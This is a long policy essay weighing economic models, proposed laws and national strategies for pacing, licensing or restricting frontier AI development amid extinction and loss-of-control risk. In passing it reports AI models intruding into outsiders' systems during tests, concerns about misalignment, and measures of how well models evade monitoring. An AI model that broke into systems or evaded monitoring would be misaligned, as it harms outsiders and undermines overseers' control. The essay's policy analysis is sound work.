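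Jones finds the results for *γ* of 1 or less unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses higher values. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion for AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions. With realistic risk aversion, they find that it may be best not to build such AI unless the risk of extinction can be reduced to zero. The result reverses only if well-being can rise without limit, and even then people should spend a great deal to reduce the danger.

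People with different incomes should also disagree. At *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of 2.5 instead of 6, and would accept more than twice the risk for the same growth.

### Waiting to learn

In Jones's model the size of the danger is known from the start. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that doesn't know whether the danger is real but can find out over time. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back.

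In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the probability that one is coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years.

A sector should switch once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which includes the chance of being stuck. Putting the example's numbers into this rule gives the share of the economy that should have switched:

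| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

The old technology grows by 2% a year in both cases. Adoption of the new one starts slowly and then speeds up. It takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology grows at the lower rate and almost 60 if it grows at the higher rate. Adoption is slower at the higher rate because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

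Private firms would switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. These results concern adoption, and in the model the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so they support keeping AI out of some schools or power stations more than they support halting training.

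### Where the evidence comes from

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and often gets the opposite result. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. In that case, if nobody uses AI, no harms are discovered, so there is no benefit to waiting.

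Suppose AI brings a benefit of 100 in each of two periods, with a 35% chance that it also does 300 of harm in each. The expected result is a loss of 5 per period, so a country that cannot learn whether AI is harmful does best not to use it. Now suppose that one period of laboratory tests, or one period of use throughout the economy, would show whether AI is harmful. The country then has a 65% chance of learning that AI is harmless and gaining 100 in the second period.

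| How people discover the harm | Can they stop using AI? | Adopt everywhere now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Yes | 60 | 65 |
| Laboratory tests | No | −10 | 65 |
| Only through use | Yes | 60 | 0 |
| Only through use | No | −10 | 0 |

If tests can reveal the technology's harm, waiting is better. If only use can reveal it and people can stop using the technology, immediate adoption is much better, even though the country expects a loss at first. If only use can reveal the harm and people can't stop, full adoption is a mistake, but a trial covering a little under half of the economy has an expected gain of about 10.

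Both assumptions are reasonable for some harms. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials but may miss effects that depend on how people respond. No such test would show whether students with AI tutors stop doing their own work after three years. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn, but leave the question to later research.

Laboratory evidence is more useful for studying loss of control, since Anthropic discovered several of its models' intrusions by searching records of its own tests. Learning by doing cannot help if the first failure kills everyone. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. A government could therefore accept Gans's argument for putting today's models into offices and still prohibit the training of much stronger ones.

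### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction from AI a subject of academic study, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that people alive today should often accept a high risk of it. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

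The simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence would stop ageing and leave them with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it increases expected lifespan if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk of death below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

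A government can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk faster than people die of other causes. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die each year. Suppose launching the AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. The first year of waiting then cuts the risk by 5 points. The 2.5% who die that year lose their chance of a much longer life, but that chance was only 50%, so the loss is equivalent to about 1.25 points. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19% but another year of waiting would lose more than it gains.

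Small changes in assumptions can reverse such results. In the basic model, launching at once is best if the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, but never launching is best if people also value each year 3% less than the year before.

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is to develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. For a government, this would mean welcoming development but delaying release. The plan depends on developers being able to study the system safely while it is still too dangerous to release. Several of the incidents in 2026 happened during tests, so there is reason to doubt that developers could contain a much stronger system.

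### What a slowdown has to produce

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines the slower pace that Amodei and others have proposed. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Slowing down alone adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so a slower pace makes people safer only if researchers use the time to find better protection.

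The paper's scenario uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies take 18 months to go from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. In the scenario, a regulator wants to keep the risk close to 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. The final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit allows. If a laboratory devoted all its computing to safety, it would need about 17 months to make up the difference.

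Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the original development path. In the scenario, a laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, so research that would have used half of it takes only an eighth if started a year later. The laboratory can use the rest for safety. Under one such plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two.

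The plan depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. Amodei's hope that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk depends on the same unknown number.

### Guessed probabilities and future people

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubled it to include lesser disasters. Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk rose from about 5% to more than 10% in a year. If the risk is treated as a single gamble, that change would cross the 7.1% limit in Jones's model and reverse the decision to develop AI. Jones also points out that the benefits and risks are connected, because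 an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is the kind most likely to be dangerous, so a government can't safely combine a high growth forecast with a low estimate of the risk.

The calculations can also contain errors. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, but Houlden later found an error in the code behind the pause results. In the corrected version, pausing was the better choice in some cases.

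The models also differ in whose lives they count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. A ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 620 million people alive today, or roughly 8% of the world's population. If only people alive today matter, that is as bad as an 8% chance of extinction. But extinction, unlike a delay, would also prevent later generations from being born, so counting them makes a long delay much easier to justify.

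Jones includes future people but treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. At *γ* = 2, giving the future more weight in the model lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. A government that says it cares about the distant future could therefore use this model to defend either welcoming or restricting frontier AI.

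### One planner and many governments

These calculations all identify the best choice for society as a whole, as if a single planner could make it. Suppose instead that AI adds 10 points a year to growth in the country that builds it and 2 points elsewhere, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction for everyone. By Jones's rule, the builder should go ahead, because 10 points is more than the 6 needed to justify that risk. Equally rich people elsewhere should want it to stop, because they gain only 2 points, but they can't vote in the builder's elections.

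A government also can't remove the whole risk by stopping if a rival carries on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, whether full-speed development would take 18 months or 36. The 12-month figure is close to an assumption, since the model is set up so that the follower needs that long to catch up.

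Bostrom accepts that nobody controls the timing and lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends. He considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The least demanding of Gan's plans needs seven and a half months of safety research before development resumes, which is longer than any American laboratory's lead over the others.

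## Admitting development under conditions

Jones's stopping rule takes the yearly risk of extinction as given and compares it with the benefits of growth. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change that chance. For him, the question is therefore "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how* we should do so". A government that agrees can let companies develop frontier AI as long as they meet its conditions.

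### Whether "how" can replace "whether"

This position assumes that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. In Amodei's examples, a criminal's chance of getting help with a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. The chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether anyone holds the model back when something looks wrong. He believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

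Some of the incidents of 2026 support Amodei. Claude models broke into outsiders' systems partly because of an avoidable configuration error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei merely asserts that good practice and moderate caution will also be enough for much stronger ones.

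Conditions can also reduce the risk a great deal without reducing it enough. At the growth that British firms expect from AI, the highest acceptable yearly extinction risk under Jones's rule is 0.15%. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% if development is careless and 0.3% under the best conditions a government can enforce. Those conditions remove 70% of the risk, but the remainder is still twice the limit, so by Jones's rule the government should refuse to allow development.

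Amodei does answer the first question. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. "How" is the more useful question only for someone who already shares these beliefs.

### When a condition becomes a ban

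A condition that no company can meet is effectively a ban. Whether a law has that effect depends largely on who has to prove what. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety policies but lets them continue. A law might instead let an agency stop any model it can show to be dangerous, so development would continue until the agency found evidence. If developers had to prove safety first, they would have to stop until someone found the proof. In October, METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but did not think the company had confidently ruled out misalignment. If the law had required that, Anthropic would have had to stop.

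In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject this last kind of rule because it would prohibit the most powerful AI for the foreseeable future. Someone who wants a prohibition might support the rule for the same reason.

The effect of a review requirement also depends on what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Suppose an agency has 60 days to examine a model but too few staff to do it. It in effect approves every model if developers may go ahead when the time runs out, and bans every model, without deciding to, if they must wait for an answer.

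### Five schemes

The EU's AI Act is in force. In the United States, President Trump issued an executive order on frontier AI in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law the same month. On November 30, Amodei published five principles for legislation. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

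| Scheme | Who is covered | What developers must show | Who checks | What the state may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | How they reduce severe risks, in general and for each model | The European AI Office | Sale in the EU |
| US order | Developers of top models who take part voluntarily | The model itself, up to 30 days before release | Federal officials | Nothing, on paper |
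| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers of the most capable models | Risk tests, safeguards and a yearly audit | A federal testing centre and private auditors | Nothing |
| Amodei's principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Safety that keeps up with ability, from the start of training | An agency or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | Release and training |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Laboratories that agree to them | Sufficient safeguards before each step up | Not specified | Nothing specified |

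### The EU AI Act and its new deadlines

The AI Act applies to models on the European market, wherever their developers train them, and largely exempts research done before a model goes on sale. It therefore sets conditions for selling frontier AI in Europe more than for developing it there. A laboratory in California that sells to Europeans already has to comply, so moving to Paris would add few duties under the Act.

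Under a Code of Practice, Winter and Bullock explain, developers of the largest models should write a framework describing how they reduce risks, and then a report on how each model complies with it. Some of these documents go to the European AI Office. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can have a model withdrawn from the market. Winter and Bullock note that the Act's definitions often leave it unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with a full set of duties, because the Act regulates models and not companies.

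The EU has postponed other parts of the Act through an amending law that took effect on July 27. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reports that rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027. The duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to an AI were not delayed as long, and enforcement began on August 2. The long delays mainly help companies that build AI into products or use it on people, and do little for a company deciding where to train a frontier model.

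### The American order and the dispute over licensing

The June order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) still considers the result a licensing system in practice. It notes that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

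No American law requires a company to get a licence before releasing a new model. But if a company expects the government to block a release that officials dislike, it will seek their approval first, and the voluntary test then works much like a licence. Lawfare's description fits how a cautious company would now behave, though two cases are limited evidence and the government could have used export controls even without the order.

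Under this kind of licence, a company can't tell which standard it has to meet, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Companies could plan more easily under an openly written licensing law, even if it were stricter.

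The heads of AI companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says calls for evaluators inside every frontier laboratory.

### What the companies would let the government stop

OpenAI says in its blueprint that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI. Under its proposed law, developers would test for severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They would also protect their unreleased models from theft, report serious incidents and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to examine the most capable models before release.

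But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The government would have some influence as a customer, because federal agencies would be barred from using unevaluated frontier systems. But it would still have no way to set the pace, as the blueprint says it should.

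Amodei's proposals have become stricter. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for the government to have the power to block or reverse their release. By November, he also wanted it to have power over training. Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) explains that under the November proposal, companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release. An agency could then block the training of a model that was too capable for its safeguards. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train.

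Amodei's proposal for how frontier AI should be developed includes a licence to train, which is a restriction in the ordinary sense. The licence requirement could halt training if safety research fell behind. He wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

The two companies also disagree about American state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they have complied. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

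All such laws need competent testers. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that government agencies can hire enough of them. Private firms could do the work, but they might repeat the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and many bad mortgage securities got top grades. Lorica would prefer a body like Underwriters Laboratories, the American organisation that tests whether electrical goods are safe, with independent standards and long experience of how products fail.

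### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

The newest of Amodei's principles would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement without banning AI from research.

In the earlier case, the model from each year's worth of progress doubles the pace of research, so successive years' worth take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and the whole series fits into one year. If researchers must wait two months before using each new model, and carry on with the previous one in the meantime, the second year's worth takes four months. They do a third of it at the old pace during the wait and the rest at the new pace in another two months. The first four years' worth then take 6, 4, 2.5 and 1.5 months, or 14 months in all instead of about 11. Progress still accelerates, but the whole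 series no longer fits into a fixed time, because a new model cannot affect the next two months of research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because the AI model that researchers keep using during the wait is only slightly worse than the new one. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would add about 190 days, and Amodei hoped for at least an extra year.

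Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a decisive one. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days.

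The company has also put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is moving over 100 more technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and its safety researchers may use a new model during the 14 days. A wait may therefore be useful more for the work researchers do during it than for the delay itself.

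A legal waiting period would need a clear definition of the work it forbids. Lorica asks whether it would count as self-improvement for a coding agent to tidy up training software, or to run experiments and pick the best results. A method for making a model more reliable could serve both safety and capability. Inspectors would need the company's internal records to tell whether such work was allowed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help, but unless outsiders could check them, regulators would have to rely on the company's word.

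### Measuring how capable AI may become

In an essay of November 30, quoted by Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Downes calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The wording allows that reading, because a limit that moves whenever a company is satisfied with its own safeguards may never stop anyone. Parekh notes that OpenAI specifies no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

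OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it gives some probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next. The *loss* is the average of −ln *p*. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the right piece a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely pieces.

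A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power, because the cap becomes weaker as methods improve. If a company finds a way to reach the same perplexity with a third of the computing power, the perplexity limit still applies. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who makes a similar point and praises OpenAI for publishing its figures.

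Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures for four OpenAI models:

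| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also objects that companies could change the loss by adjusting their training data or the format of the test. Worse, a cap would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

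Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still grew about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies under a cap would look harder for other ways to improve.

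Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall ability, of how well a model can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to manipulate than a single measure, but it would give companies more to argue about when one measure passes a limit and the others don't. Governments would also have trouble using the loss figures because each company measures loss with its own code. Outsiders can compare how fast two companies' curves fall, but not their levels. A legal limit would require one common test that inspectors could run.

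### Building the state's capacity first

Winter and Bullock would postpone most of these decisions. Their strategy, *radical optionality*, is to avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on the government's ability to regulate well later. It depends on four assumptions:

1. AI as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to deal with its benefits and risks.
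3. Such a technology, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for this, so they can't wait until the technology is here.

The government would start by collecting information. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required developers to report their safety tests and their protection against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Winter and Bullock also want outside audits, protection for employees who report dangers, and more money for public testing.

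Where governments write rules, Winter and Bullock prefer ones that take effect only when a specified event occurs, with definitions that an agency can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another law to change the threshold.

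Winter and Bullock argue against leaving AI to the market because nobody would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, and because an unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly and badly in a crisis. They also argue against strict rules now because governments have been terrible at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

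Their plan wastes little if the danger turns out to be small. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to switch from preparation to action, while companies and investors argue that it isn't. Amodei thinks this moment has already come. In June he wrote that Anthropic had supported measures to preserve options while the risks were unclear, but that "now the risks are clearly here". Winter and Bullock allow for such a switch, but a government that has only just started hiring would be unprepared for it.

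They also argue that supporters of tougher measures should back their proposal because it is more realistic. In April they wrote that a moratorium on data centre construction had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in America or Europe. In July New York's governor ordered one for large sites. Although it was limited to one state and one year, it suggests that what is politically feasible can change faster than institutions do.

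### Rules that grow and permissions that last

Tyler Cowen argued for light regulation on October 22. He thinks much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive, so a period with too few does little harm because "overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger". EconoTimes points out that he offered no data and did not say how much oversight would be too much.

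Cowen's argument works for costs that people can add up over time. If a country loses some income to fraud now and some to excessive paperwork later, lenient early rules may roughly balance strict later ones. The argument doesn't work for a catastrophe, since strict rules in 2060 can't make up for a pandemic in 2028. Recent AI policy gives his forecast mixed support. The EU postponed major parts of its Act before they applied, and the American government abandoned the Biden-era reporting rule after Trump revoked the order behind it.

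People who favour restriction worry, by contrast, that a permission is hard to withdraw once given. A company that has built a laboratory employs voters, pays taxes and has signed long contracts for chips. Closing it would cause visible losses and probably lawsuits, which the government could mostly have avoided by refusing permission at the start. Amodei cites a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A government that admits development to learn about the risks may therefore have less power to act by the time it learns of them.

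Both patterns can occur in the same industry. Governments have been adding car safety rules for a century, yet no large country has seriously considered banning cars. Frontier AI could likewise end up with many rules about paperwork and labels while governments never reconsider whether to allow its development.

Governments can make a permission easier to withdraw by granting it for one training run at a time, or by letting it expire unless the developer meets the conditions again. The government then only has to decline the next application, and the developer knows from the start that this could happen. This would work for models that stay on the developer's own computers, but not for open-weight models.

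## The choice for countries that do not build frontier models

A government can control frontier training through licences only if a company wants to train there, and most governments have never had a company ask. If Kenya or Portugal banned frontier training, no laboratory would close, and their people would still be affected by the cyberattacks, job losses and cheaper services that come from other countries' models.

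The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). They cite a ranking whose top fifty models all come from those two countries, so even France's Mistral is absent from the top fifty. Policy writers call the richer countries outside this pair *middle powers*.

A few middle powers could still slow development abroad. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in making the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. The Dutch and South Korean governments could withhold these products, though the United States might retaliate. For most other countries, the first choice is which models to let in and how far to depend on them.

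### Five options and what they cost

Countries that do not build frontier models can combine several of the options below. The cost estimates for open-weight models and data centres come from Woodward and Rogoyski, and the one for a joint frontier model comes from Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026).

| Option | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on foreign models | Subscriptions | Rules on use at home, and whatever the contract promises |
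| Run open-weight models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical services | A copy that nobody abroad can switch off |
| Host data centres for foreign companies | Nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, which host and company can share | Bargaining power, and local law over the site |
| Build a frontier model with other countries | About $500 billion over four years | Part-ownership of the model |
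| Limit entry | Lost output and poorer services | Rules on sale and use at home, but no protection from attacks abroad |

Most national models with a known origin are foreign open-weight models with extra training on local data, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank that tracks these projects. Three-fifths of the original models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. The extra training costs only a few million dollars, but a government also needs the computers and staff to run the resulting model. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run its open-weight Kimi K3.

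Open-weight models can also be noticeably weaker than closed ones. In July, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, an open-weight model, try to break into a simulated company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary office work.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, prefers hosting as a near-term strategy, in which middle powers build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American AI companies. In return, any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he advises governments to sign with the companies rather than with Washington, because a company with billions invested abroad will lobby against cutting off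 the host country's access.

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra calls this kind of integration "a recipe for further capture" in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). Hosting does leave a country exposed. It might discourage the American government from restricting a model, but it can't undo a restriction. The legal duty falls on the company that supplies the model, so customers lose access wherever the computers are.

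Hosting AI infrastructure can also constrain a country's foreign policy. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and agreed a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus. It had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Dependence on the United States is common even in AI projects that governments call sovereign. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* covers more than 170 of these projects, and its figures imply that about half have an American company as a partner.

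### How a builder country cuts off access

Under existing export control law, the US Commerce Department can cut off a foreign hospital's AI by sending the supplier a letter saying that it now needs a licence to supply the product to foreigners. Officials had used export controls on chips, but had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export until they sent the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the department had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

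A supplier's bankruptcy would cause similar disruption, but a government that cuts off access can also restore it selectively. It can favour allies that buy its equipment or that avoid its rivals, which makes access a bargaining tool. Attackers can keep using open-weight models or open ordinary accounts under false names, so a country may lose the best tools for defence while its enemies keep nearly equivalent ones.

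Open-weight models offer some protection, but China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. The United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, those allies would depend on Washington for both their main supply and their fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the model files themselves and keep enough computers to run them.

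Supporters of building domestic models compare relying on foreign AI to relying on GPS. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

Export controls on software often fail eventually. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread anyway, and the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a control can do real harm for months or years before it fails. They acknowledge that they are generalising from a single episode.

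### The sovereignty a small country can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little AI capability has no realistic chance of training frontier models independently. They think it is more useful to ask which parts of AI a state can control, and at what cost. Such a country can run capable models on its own computers for essential services, control the data the models use, adapt them to its language and employ people who can test them.

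A determined state can also build a model that matches an older frontier model. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after three years the same performance takes about 1/23 as much. But by then frontier models will be more capable, and so will attackers who can use them.

A fallback model can be valuable even if it is worse than a frontier model. Suppose AI adds 2% to the output of a country that produces $500 billion a year. Losing access to AI for a month would cost about $830 million. If firms and ministries could switch to a model that provides 90% of the benefit, the loss would be about $83 million. The cheap systems in Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate would cover only government and critical services, so most firms would have to arrange their own fallback. They would also need to practise switching, because a model that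 has not been connected to a hospital's records, for example, would be little help to the hospital during a cut-off.

### Whether a country can free-ride

If AI follows the pattern that Nordhaus found for earlier innovations, most of its value will go to users. A country can then do well as a free rider, buying models that others paid to develop.

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to keep prices down because customers can easily change providers. In the spring of 2026, MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. They also think a lack of intelligence rarely holds organisations back. A tax authority could use today's models to spot suspected fraud, but it would still have to justify each decision in law and hear appeals. A slightly better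 model would not shorten that process much.

The research group Forethought adds that AI needs factories, expert knowledge and other inputs to create value, and that most of these are outside the United States. Much of the gain could therefore arise in other countries too.

Leicht thinks the default outcome is nearly the reverse. He told 80,000 Hours that countries without their own frontier models "capture all the risk" while getting as little of the benefit as possible. His argument has several steps:

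1. Frontier companies use their best models to build the next ones, so their lead grows.
2. Governments restrict the strongest models, so competitors can no longer study or imitate them.
3. Firms with access improve their products sooner, and each improvement helps with the next.
4. Countries without access lose the economic weight they need to resist demands for land, resources or military bases.

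Concerns about the risks of frontier AI are largely justified. In tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 in AI use. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. A country that had banned AI would have been no safer from either kind of attack, though ordinary precautions such as updating software would have helped.

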